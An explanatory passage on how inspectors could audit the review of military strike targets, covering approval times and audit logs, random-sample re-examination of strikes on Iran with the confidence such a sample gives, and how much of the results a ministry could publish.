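Review times can reveal a bad process, but they can't prove that a review was careful. If one officer approved 200 targets in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each, inspectors would need to find out whether somebody else had examined the targets properly beforehand. A file may stay open for 30 minutes while the officer is away from the desk. An audit log that shows which images and reports the officer opened is harder to fake, though officers who fear blame may click through everything without reading it.

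The best check is to re-examine a random sample of approved targets. If independent reviewers examined 300 randomly chosen strikes from the more than 13,500 on Iran and found none wrongful, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the strikes were wrongful. That would still allow for up to about 135 wrongful strikes. A larger sample would narrow the range, but reviewers may not be able to tell what some destroyed buildings were used for.

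Armed forces have a reason to keep some details of their review process secret, mainly the exact rules, because an enemy who knew which conditions trigger a longer review could try to create them. A ministry could still wait some months and then publish how many strikes were sampled and how many were found wrongful, without revealing how to avoid the next strike.
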